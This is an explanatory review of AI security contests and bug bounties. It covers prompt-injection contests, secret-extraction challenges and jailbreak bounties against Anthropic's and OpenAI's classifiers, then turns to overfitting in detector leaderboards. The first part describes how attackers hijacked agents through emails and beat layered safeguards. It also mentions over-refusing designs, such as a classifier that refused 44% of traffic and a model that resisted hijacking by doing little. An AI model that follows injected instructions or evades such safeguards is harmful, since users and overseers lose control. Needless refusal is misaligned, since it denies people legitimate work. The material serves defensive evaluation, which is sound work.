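Opus 5 was the most robust model in the comparison. Attackers succeeded less often with 15 attempts against it than with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol. Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, and two other versions of GPT-5.6 had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. These results don't measure how much models have improved since the 2025 contests, because the attacks and the number of attempts were different.

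Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November, tests eleven models with only one fixed attack message. On one of its two benchmarks, the attack's success rate ranged from zero for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 to 43.4% for Inkling 1T.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, compares models by the estimated cost of getting past their safeguards. The group tested whether attackers could reliably get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted everything the group tried, and the group found no general method costing less than an estimated $14,000. The cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models. Cost is more useful to a defender than a success rate, but its accuracy depends on the group's estimate of what attackers would have to pay for.

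In October 2026, Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, again on indirect prompt injection, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios appeared weekly until 2 November. The company does not seem to have published the results yet.

### Real attackers and unbroken models

The number of successful real-world attacks depends on how many people attack and how often they succeed. A contest measures only how often its participants succeed under its own conditions. In the indirect-injection contest, those conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any extra filters around the models.

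Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to single-turn attacks, but that holds only for attackers no better than those who took part. A real attacker would usually know less, but might have more skill, more time or much more to gain than a share of $40,000.

A model that no attack has broken may only have faced weak attacks. In Reflection's comparison, attacks on its own model, Beam, succeeded 3.1% and 3.6% of the time on the two benchmarks. When Reflection added a short warning to the model's instructions, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. Gray Swan then tested Beam with Shade, which could make up to 200 attempts per scenario and adapt to the responses. Single attempts at indirect injection rarely worked, but Shade eventually succeeded in most scenarios. The test conditions differed, and Beam may not have had the added warning in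 Gray Swan's tests. Even so, the *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that other attack messages might work even if one fixed message never does.

A model can also resist hijacking by doing very little. In Reflection's tests, attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one benchmark, well below the rate for Beam. But Nemotron completed just 61% of that benchmark's ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with 88% for Beam. The 2025 agent contest partly addressed this problem by setting aside $10,000 for participants who found cases where an agent refused a legitimate request.

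Gray Swan sells testing and protection to AI companies, and its *Latest News* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its users. Anthropic proposed the indirect-injection contest, helped to design it and had the best-ranked models. There is no particular reason to doubt the ranking, because the random model names made it harder for participants to favour anyone and two government institutes received the full data. But the organisers chose the scenarios with advice from companies whose models they would compare.

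### Who gets the successful attacks

The HackAPrompt organisers published everything in 2023, but doing so is riskier when the attacks work on agents that can spend money or delete files. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model in the contest, between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the saved attacks on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Leaking the few attacks that beat the strongest model would therefore put nearly all the other models at risk.

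Dziemian's team published 95 attacks, about 1% of the total, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and can use them to train later models. The British and American institutes received the full collection, and CAISI says it will use the data to improve its security tests and advise on future contests.

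This arrangement protects hosted models better than open-weight ones, because a developer can update a model on its own servers but can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. Outside researchers can run their own attacks in the published test environments or ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full benchmark, but they can't read all 8,648 successful attacks to see how many different weaknesses those attacks exploit.

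## Contests and bounties that test one named safeguard

Some contests and bounties have participants attack one particular filter around a model, unlike Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, where the organisers asked developers to switch off any extra filters. The filter's owner can use the result to decide whether to rely on the filter, though the result is hardest to interpret when nobody succeeds.

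### Forty-four defences of a secret

In 2024, the SaTML conference held a contest in which teams had to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret string in its instructions (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*). A defence could combine extra instructions to the chatbot, a short program that edited its answers and a second language model that did the same. To rule out defences that refused everything, the organisers checked that each defended chatbot could still do unrelated tasks. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

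Attackers could first practise freely on copies with random secrets. They then had a limited number of scored attempts at the real one. The best defence was the one the fewest teams broke.

Attackers broke all 44 defences. Only 4% of the 137,063 conversations revealed a secret, but attackers usually tried many times. There were 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence it tried, and the team eventually succeeded in about half of them (610).

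Attackers often guessed correctly that other teams had built defences like their own. For example, all three winning defences used fake secrets as decoys. Two teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, won awards for both defence and attack. The contest used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now very old, and defenders could not retrain them, so the result is weak evidence of what a developer could build today.

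### Amazon's reward for staying useful

SaTML's organisers treated usefulness as pass or fail, so a team gained nothing by exceeding the minimum, whereas Amazon made usefulness part of the score. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament between ten university teams. Five built automated attackers and five built coding assistants meant to be safe. The defending teams all started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, according to an Amazon announcement quoted by UC Santa Barbara.

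The attacking programs talked to each assistant over several turns and tried to get unsafe code from it. Amazon judged the results using human experts and a program that scans code for flaws. It also checked whether the assistants wrote working code and penalised assistants that blocked too much, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Each team received $250,000 in sponsorship. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won among the defenders and Purdue University among the attackers, according to Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*.

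The ranking shows which assistant best balanced safety and usefulness by Amazon's measures, but each assistant faced only five attackers, too few to show that any of them was safe enough to use.

In the second year, Amazon announced in its *Call for Proposals* that it would rank defenders on improvements in both coding ability and security. Attackers also had to build simulated ordinary customers, and scored points if those customers behaved like people and ended up with useful applications. A defender therefore can't do well by treating every customer as an attacker.

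### Microsoft's simulated email assistant

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest compared several prompt-injection defences in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants tried to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message by emailing it. To succeed, an email had to reach the assistant, get past the defence and trigger exactly the required action. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 839 participants and 461,640 attempts.

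Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier, looks for injected instructions. Spotlighting marks the emails so that the model can distinguish them from the user's request. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails for signs that its task has changed. The fourth defence was an AI judge, a language model told to flag injections. Participants knew in general terms how each defence worked and could see which steps of their attack had succeeded.

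The first column of figures below comes from a first-round task in which the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini and attackers had to steal a number from another email. The second is the average across all first-round tasks, and the third comes from a later test on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

| Defence | Teams that beat it, of those that tried | Average attempts before a team's first success | False alarms on real emails |
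|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not listed | not listed |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4% |
| AI judge | 32% | 506 | 5% |
| All together | 17% | not listed | 10% |

The average number of attempts leaves out teams that gave up, so it understates how hard the defences were to beat.

In a later re-run, the AI judge detected 99.4% of the 25,323 first-round attacks that had made the assistant try to send a message. Yet almost a third of the teams that faced the judge in the task above beat it. Teams in that task could adapt their attacks to the judge, whereas many of the re-run attacks had been written with other defences in mind.

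For the second round, Microsoft updated the detectors, added warnings to the assistant's instructions and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the combined defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. But a leaderboard snapshot shows three successful attacks against them when the assistant ran on Phi-3, an open-weight model, so GPT-4o-mini's own resistance probably helped.

In the Enron test, the combined detectors also flagged one in ten ordinary emails, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for real use. The second-round combination had extra layers, so its false-positive rate may have been different.

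### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Anthropic has published detailed results for its constitutional classifiers, which block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution", and a language model generates training examples from it. In the original design, one classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop the answer midway.

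In 2024, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. To count as a full break, or "universal jailbreak", a single approach had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The top reward was $15,000.

None of the 113 reports met this standard. Nine answered more than six questions in at least half the detail, but none answered more than five in full detail. Anthropic scaled its payments to the number of questions answered and paid out $95,000 in total. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) puts the effort at more than 3,000 hours, which is cautious given the paper's central estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

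However, the prototype was too strict to use because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude website. The company then developed a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The bounty participants had not attacked this version, but in a test with 10,000 computer-generated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

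Anthropic opened a public demonstration of its improved system from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

The contest had no prize until 5 February, when the company offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the four successful participants $55,000 in total.

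### Cheaper classifiers and further breaks

Anthropic continued to run bounties by invitation. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a full break of classifiers it had not yet deployed, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The top reward later rose to $35,000.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system. It defines a high-risk flaw as an attack that answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and a full break as one that answers all eight.

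| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Full breaks among them | Relative computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

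The second version let the classifier read each answer together with the request, which closed gaps that attackers had found. The third saved money by sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the fourth, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already calculates, so it takes almost no extra computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

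The four full breaks of the first version took an average of 27 hours each, according to the people who found them. The 2024 prototype had the same basic design and had survived thousands of hours of attacks. But it refused far more requests, and the questions, rewards and guarded model were different, so it isn't clear how much the extra refusals contributed to its strength.

The final version's single flaw is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. If this version had been no better than the first, one would expect about 3.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts. Assuming that flaws turn up independently and at a constant rate, the chance of finding no more than one would be

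e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

The drop in cost is much more certain, because it doesn't depend on a handful of successful attacks.

The third version shows that a safeguard can survive a bounty and still be breakable. Nobody in the bounty fully broke it, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

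Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. An outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that the company acknowledged the British government's AI security institute had made early progress towards one.

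Three days later, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as minor. The model had identified some software vulnerabilities and shown how to exploit one of them, but Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same.

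The Amazon researchers had not found a universal jailbreak, so the bounty result was still correct. But the bounty had not covered the kind of bypass that prompted the government to act. Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such bypasses from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the technique works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. The company also opened a programme for researchers to report cybersecurity bypasses. A shared scale could prevent some arguments about severity, though people would still need to agree on the facts. Kovacs reports that in another dispute over Fable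 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs a researcher presented did not come from the model.

### OpenAI's permanent bounty

OpenAI turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme in July 2026 and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers GPT-5.6 and later models, and covered GPT-5.5 until 27 July. Participants must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

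The rules for a full break have varied. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), one prompt had to get answers to ten questions, and a team that needed several prompts could win a separate $10,000 prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation, and OpenAI said it might reward partial successes. When the company announced the permanent programme, it didn't disclose whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

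### How much an unbroken record proves

Suppose that participants find full breaks at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in N hours is

P(no break) = e^(−rN)

If testers break a safeguard at an average rate of r times per hour, the chance of seeing no breaks in N hours falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A test with no breaks rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than 3/N. For the 4,720 hours spent on Anthropic's prototype, that limit is one break per 1,570 hours. For the 1,000 hours reported for Fable 5, it is one break per 330 hours, or about two months of full-time work by one person.

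Even this limit holds only if every hour of testing is equally useful. In the 2025 demonstration, nobody passed for five days and then four participants did, which suggests that people needed time to learn. Many short efforts also can't replace a long one. The only high-risk flaw in the final version of Anthropic's classifiers took 30 hours to find, so 100 people who each worked alone for ten hours might well have missed it, despite spending 1,000 hours in total.

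Total hours also don't show differences in skill. Active participants in the 2024 bounty averaged about 26 hours each, and they included professors, experienced testers and newcomers. The hours spent by the best few would be more informative to a defender than the total.

Payment affects who takes part and how hard they try. The 2024 bounty paid an average of about $20 per estimated hour. The demonstration paid about $15, and all of that money went to four participants. Many security specialists can earn more elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues point out that the 2024 participants also had little reason to improve an answer once it was half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

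A low payout is ambiguous too. The forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that OpenAI's general safety bounty had rewarded only six reports since July 2025. The post suggests the most likely reason is that the systems are mostly robust, but says too few people may have known about the bounty or OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and why.

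A contest's rules can make an attack easier or harder than it would be in reality. In Anthropic's demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't block people who kept setting them off. But vetting keeps out capable people without a record in the field, and a deadline stops work that a patient attacker would continue.

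The definition of a break may matter most. Sharma and colleagues argue for counting only universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. Willison (2025), a software developer, objected that an attack that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

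That argument is reasonable for novices but weaker for an expert who is missing one step, or for anyone who can find the rest elsewhere. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since an attack that works on one question often works on similar ones. A partial break can also score higher than its seriousness warrants. Many of the best reports in the 2024 bounty exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers.

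Despite these limits, outsiders find problems that a developer's own tests miss. One 2024 report at first appeared to show a full break of the safeguard, but the cause was a programming error that let the model continue briefly after the classifier had signaled it to stop. A test of the classifier alone would not have revealed this error. In Anthropic's automated tests of the improved classifiers, no single method of altering the questions got answers to all ten, but a participant in the public demonstration found a universal jailbreak within a week.

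Human-written attacks can also expose weaknesses in standard benchmarks. Meta's SecAlign model, which was trained to resist prompt injection, had a failure rate below 5% on earlier benchmarks. When Microsoft researchers tried attacks from LLMail-Inject on it, 32% succeeded.

A result applies only to the version of the safeguard that people attacked. Fable 5 returned in July with a classifier that didn't exist during its pre-launch bounty. A permanent programme such as OpenAI's can test safeguards as they change, but only if enough skilled people keep trying to break them.

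## Why scores fall between public and hidden tests

A detector can do worse on the hidden test because its team overfitted to the public one, because the hidden data differs in kind, or because the metric turns a modest change into a large one. Luck also matters when a test is small. The table compares public and hidden scores for the contests that published both.

| Contest and entry | Metric | Public score | Hidden score | Change in rank | Did the hidden data differ in kind? |
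|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake Detection Challenge 2020, The Medics | Log loss | 0.253 | 0.437 | 17th to 5th | Yes, half came from the internet |
| The same entry, Facebook's own clips only | Log loss | 0.253 | 0.216 | – | Slightly, with some new distortions |
| Deepfake Detection Challenge 2020, IQT Labs | Log loss | 0.44 | 0.56 | Down one place | Yes, half came from the internet |
| TrojAI round 4, leader on the test models | Log loss | 0.322 | 0.323 | – | Probably not |
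| TrojAI round 8, leader on the test models | Log loss | 0.307 | 0.436 | – | Probably not |
| SAFE 2025, average of the top five | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.84 | – | Yes, seven new video generators |
| DeepID 2025, Sunlight | F1 | 0.991 | 0.719 | 1st to 3rd of six | Yes, real documents |
| DeepID 2025, UAM-Biometrics | F1 | 0.712 | 0.788 | 6th to 1st of six | Yes, real documents |
| NTIRE 2026, AntInternational | AUROC | 0.923 | 0.869 | 1st to 3rd | Yes, a new forgery method and new damage |
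| NTIRE 2026, ShallowReal | AUROC | 0.922 | 0.917 | 2nd to 1st | Yes, a new forgery method and new damage |
| RADAR 2026, leader in practice | Equal error rate | 1.3% | 5.7% | 1st to 2nd | Yes, new languages and distortions |
| RADAR 2026, another team | Equal error rate | 16.0% | 8.0% | 10th to 3rd | Yes, new languages and distortions |

Lower is better for log loss and equal error rate, and higher is better for AUROC and F1. The DeepID rows compare results on invented cards, like those the teams trained on, with results on real documents.

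### The same source or a new one

Most large falls occurred in contests where the organisers introduced a new source of data or new forgery methods. When the hidden data came from the same source as the public data, scores usually changed little or improved, as The Medics' did on Facebook's own clips.

Adaptive overfitting is an unlikely cause of the gaps in NTIRE, because Hopf and colleagues allowed each team one submission on the public test, so nobody could adjust a detector in response to its score. All seven detectors that the organisers ran on the hidden images still did worse, by 0.038 on average. The new forgery method and the new damage are therefore the more likely cause.

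A 2021 speech contest is useful because its tracks had the same rules but different data. *ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-week practice phase with up to three submissions a day, followed by a final test with only one. Practice and final scores were close in the track on replayed recordings, where an attacker plays a recorded voice into a microphone. In the deepfake track the final scores were much worse, and the organisers called this overfitting. Repeated submission seems not to have been the main problem, because it should have lowered scores in every track.

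The deepfake track's final test also included speech from collections that the organisers had not disclosed, and it had 93 speakers, compared with 67 in the practice test. In *ASVspoof 2021*, a longer analysis of the same contest, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) concluded that the detectors coped fairly well with compression but did not generalise from one source of speech to another. Because the detectors were fitted too closely to a source rather than to a leaderboard, a stricter limit on submissions would probably not have helped.

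A new kind of attacker can lower a score even more. The denoiser that won Google Brain's 2017 contest had an average accuracy of 95.3% against the contest's attacks and 0% against attackers who had its code. Those figures come from separate experiments, so they don't belong in the table, but the cause is similar in that the defence had faced only one kind of attacker.

### Exceptions in both directions

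TrojAI's round 8 doesn't fit the pattern. The leader's log loss rose by 0.129 on the holdout models, although NIST kept those models to check for overfitting, not to introduce new trojans. The figures from Reese and colleagues don't show whether overfitting or harder holdout models caused the rise.

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a clearer case of adaptive overfitting, in a Kaggle contest on finding the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. Its public results show a sharp peak that is missing from its hidden results. However, the top ten were close together, and eighth was still a high finish among nearly 2,000 participants.

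New data doesn't always lower scores. ShallowReal lost only 0.005, less than the standard error of its score. In the SAFE contest, a team that had trained on more than 45 video generators lost far less on the withheld generators than a team that had trained on only one. In DeepID, UAM-Biometrics had a higher F1 on real documents, according to a table in Korshunov and colleagues' paper, although their text says every method's F1 fell. The size of a fall therefore depends on how the team trained its detector as well as on how much the data changed.

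### What 120 Kaggle contests show

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for adaptive overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle usually divides the test items between the public and hidden sets at random. When it does, the two sets contain the same kind of items, so a gap in scores must come from overfitting or chance.

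For each of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the researchers averaged the difference between public and hidden accuracy over all submissions. Most averages were between −2 and +2 percentage points, and they were about as often negative as positive, as chance would produce. Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not properly randomised how they divided the data. Three had a public or hidden set of between 90 and 209 items, and the fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

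Roelofs and colleagues examined the best 10% of entries separately because overfitting should be worst at the top of the public leaderboard. They calculated how often a random division of the test items would produce a gap between public and hidden scores as large as the one observed. The gaps were larger than chance would explain, but in the most popular contests they were only about one percentage point. The researchers concluded that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reusing a test set.

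*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review, is more pessimistic, arguing that entrants can easily overfit to a public leaderboard. It illustrates this with the contests that had the largest average gaps between public and hidden scores. Those contests are the most likely to have had unusual data or a tiny test set, so they are weak evidence about ordinary contests.

The reassuring result applies better to deepfake contests than to trojan contests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a test of at least 10,000 items, counting the public and hidden parts together. Facebook's contest had 14,000 clips, but NTIRE's had 2,000 images, and the spacecraft contest run by Kotowski and colleagues had only 45 models. TrojAI's perfect scores on language models came from a test with 12 models. A trained network costs far more to make than a photograph, so luck and overfitting will probably always affect trojan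 contests more.

Roelofs and colleagues also warn against treating changes in rank as evidence of overfitting. When many entries have nearly the same score, small random differences can move them many places. WM's jump from 37th to second in the 2020 deepfake contest is less dramatic given that less than 0.01 in log loss separated the top five. In a Kaggle contest on photo quality, Blum and Hardt found that the top entry on the public leaderboard was not significantly better than seven of the next nine.

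### How the Ladder limits overfitting

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, withholds small improvements because they may be luck. The organiser chooses a step size, η, and follows a simple rule for each submission:

1. Measure the entry's error on the public test set.
2. If the error is lower than the team's last published score by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, show the old score again.

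With η = 0.01, a team's first five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Measured error | Needed for a new score | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.304 | Any score | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.296 | Below 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.287 | Below 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.283 | Below 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.262 | Below 0.28 | 0.26 |

The team doesn't find out that its second submission was slightly better than its first. Someone who submits random guesses and keeps the lucky ones needs to see such small improvements. Since the error can't go below zero, the published score can improve only about 1/η times, or 100 times here, however many entries the team submits.

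Blum and Hardt proved limits on how far the published score can be from the truth. For k submissions and n test items, and leaving out constant factors:

ordinary leaderboard under attack: error of at least √(k/n)

Ladder: error of at most (log k / n)^(1/3)

If a team makes 10,000 submissions instead of 100, the first expression grows tenfold and the second by only 26%.

A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so the researchers also designed a version that calculates the step from the submissions. It compares each new entry with the team's previous best on every test item, and publishes the new score only if the average improvement is larger than about one standard error (s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of test items). When the researchers applied it to 1,785 real submissions from the photo contest, the ranking hardly changed, because there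 had been little overfitting to prevent.

They suggest this is because many entrants use the leaderboard only to check whether a new version is clearly better than their last one, and so unknowingly follow the Ladder's rule.

The Ladder works less well when a team has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and that halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many items. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small, which would rule out the method for many trojan contests. The Ladder also doesn't address distribution shift.

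### Many attempts and one published score

A developer can also inflate its score by testing many versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. The site let a few companies test several models privately and publish the score of the one they preferred, and Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several versions to the real site and found that a developer can gain an advantage even if the versions are identical.

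Hidden tests become less reliable in a similar way if organisers keep reusing them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest on reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. If 10,000 entries could each solve half of all such tasks, and their results were independent, the luckiest would score about 69%. Real entries resemble one another, so luck would add less, but a record score on such a test still deserves some suspicion.

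### When the metric exaggerates the fall

Log loss can rise sharply even when a detector ranks fakes above real clips just as accurately as before. In this invented example, the fakes in the hidden test look more realistic, and the detector gives every clip a lower probability of being fake. Each test has six clips, listed from the highest score to the lowest.

| Clip | Truth | Public test | Hidden test |
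|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fake | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2 | fake | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 3 | real | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 4 | fake | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 5 | real | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 6 | real | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| **AUROC** | | **89%** | **89%** |
| **Log loss** | | **0.344** | **0.690** |

In both tests, the fake scores higher in eight of the nine fake-real pairs, so the AUROC is the same. But the log loss doubles in the hidden test, to almost what the detector would get by answering 0.5 every time. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three fakes in the public test and only one in the hidden test. With a threshold of 0.2, it would catch two again without a false alarm, but its user would need labelled examples of the new kind to know that.

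Badly adjusted probabilities explain only a small part of the fall in scores in the 2020 deepfake contest. The winner's log loss was 0.198 on Facebook's clips and 0.661 on the internet clips, where Dolhansky and colleagues report a best AUROC of 0.734. If half of the internet clips were fake and the scores for real and fake clips followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC and perfectly adjusted probabilities would have had a log loss of about 0.60. By this rough estimate, badly adjusted probabilities added only about 0.06 to the winner's log loss, and the other 0.40 of the rise came from a poorer ability to tell real from fake. If the winner's own AUROC was below 0.734, badly adjusted probabilities added even less.

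Badly adjusted probabilities can't explain the drops in score in the NTIRE and SAFE contests, because both used AUROC. By contrast, one entry in the fifth ASVspoof contest did very well at its best threshold but would have accepted every fake at the organisers' fixed threshold.

### Comparisons to avoid

Facebook's headline figures of 82.56% and 65.18% belong to different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure how far any detector's score fell. Scores for different tasks aren't comparable either. In the 2023 trojan contest, recovering the planted triggers was much harder than producing the harmful outputs, as Maloyan and colleagues point out, so the difference between the winner's scores on the two tasks doesn't measure a drop from public to hidden tests.

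DeepID's two F1 scores are only partly comparable, because F1 depends on the threshold and on the share of documents that are forged. If F1 is calculated for the forged class, a program that called every document forged would score 0.80 on a set that was two-thirds forged, like DeepID's training data, and 0.67 on one that was half forged.

In two tracks of ASVspoof 2021, even the scoring formula changed between the practice and final tests, because it included a voice-recognition system's errors, which differed between the two. The change had little effect on scores. In the replay track, a detector that rejected 10% of genuine recordings and accepted 10% of fakes would have scored 0.386 in the practice test and 0.384 in the final.

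For some contests, outsiders can't calculate the gap between public and hidden test scores. Huster and colleagues note that the organisers of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge released the networks from all three stages but labels only for the training networks.

### What a gap tells a buyer

A buyer should first ask whether the public and hidden data were of the same kind. If they were, the hidden score is the better estimate, and the public one was probably inflated by overfitting or luck. If they were not, both scores may be accurate, and the more useful one comes from the data most like the buyer's own. A newsroom that checks videos from the internet should expect results closer to The Medics' log loss of 0.662 on internet clips than to their 0.253 on the public leaderboard. A poorly placed threshold is the easiest problem to fix if the buyer has labelled examples to set a new one.

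The gap between a detector's public and hidden test scores poorly predicts how it will handle the next change. AntInternational's AUROC fell by 0.054 when the organisers added one forgery method and two kinds of damage, but another forgery method might cause no fall or a much larger one.

Detectors can score about the same on public and hidden tests and still generalize poorly if the hidden test contained nothing new. TrojAI's round 4 detectors had similar scores on the test and holdout models, yet most did poorly on models from other rounds. In ASVspoof 2021's replay track, practice and final scores were close partly because the teams had trained on simulated rooms and their detectors struggled with real ones in both phases.

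Scores would be most misleading if the same accidental clue appeared in both tests. In DeepID's training data, for example, the genuine and forged images had different JPEG quality settings. If organisers prepared every test set this way, a detector that had learned only this difference could get excellent public and hidden scores with no gap between them. It would still miss any forgery saved at the setting used for genuine images.

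## What became of the winning methods

It is much easier to find out who won a detector contest than who uses the winning detector. A company that runs one has good reason to keep quiet about it, since any description would help people who want to get past it. The evidence that does exist fits on a scale of five steps:

1. The team releases its code.
2. Other researchers reuse the method.
3. Someone adapts it into a product.
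4. An organisation runs it in production, as part of its everyday work.
5. Its output changes somebody's decision.

A method can skip steps, because a company may use it without anyone releasing the code. A step with no public record is unknown and may well have happened. The table gives the highest step for which there is evidence, and it includes two contests from fields other than detection.

| Winning method | Highest step with evidence | What remains unknown |
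|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detectors, 2020 | 2 | Whether Facebook used their ideas |
| Image denoiser, 2017 | 2 | Any use outside research |
| TrojAI detectors, 2020–2024 | 2 | Any use by an agency or company |
| British deepfake finalists, 2024 | 3, with user trials | Whether anyone bought them |
| Netflix Progress Prize algorithms, 2007 | 4 | – |
| DARPA's bug-finding systems, 2025 | 5 | How many run outside their own teams |

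### The deepfake detectors and the denoiser

Researchers used the code released by the winners of the 2020 deepfake challenge in later studies. Trabelsi's team re-ran all five winning entries, Groh's team compared the performance of a leading entry with that of more than 15,000 people, and Neekhara's team showed how to fool the detectors.

The only evidence of use beyond research is statements from June 2020 about what Facebook planned to do. VentureBeat reported that Facebook intended to use the findings to improve its existing detector. The company had ruled out running the winner's software, so the contest could have contributed only ideas to that detector, which outsiders can't inspect.

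The denoiser that won Google Brain's 2017 contest has a similar record. TSAIL's code page, *Guided-Denoise*, offers the trained models and the scripts that generate the training attacks, so others can run the defence or rebuild it. Researchers reused it mainly as a target. Athalye and Carlini cut its accuracy to 0%, and Xie's team compared it with the design that won in 2018. It is unknown whether anyone used the denoiser to protect a deployed classifier, though after 2018 a buyer who expected well-informed attackers had little reason to.

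### TrojAI after the last round

IARPA, which sponsored TrojAI, said the program's goal was "easily integrable software" that could check an AI system for trojans before deployment.

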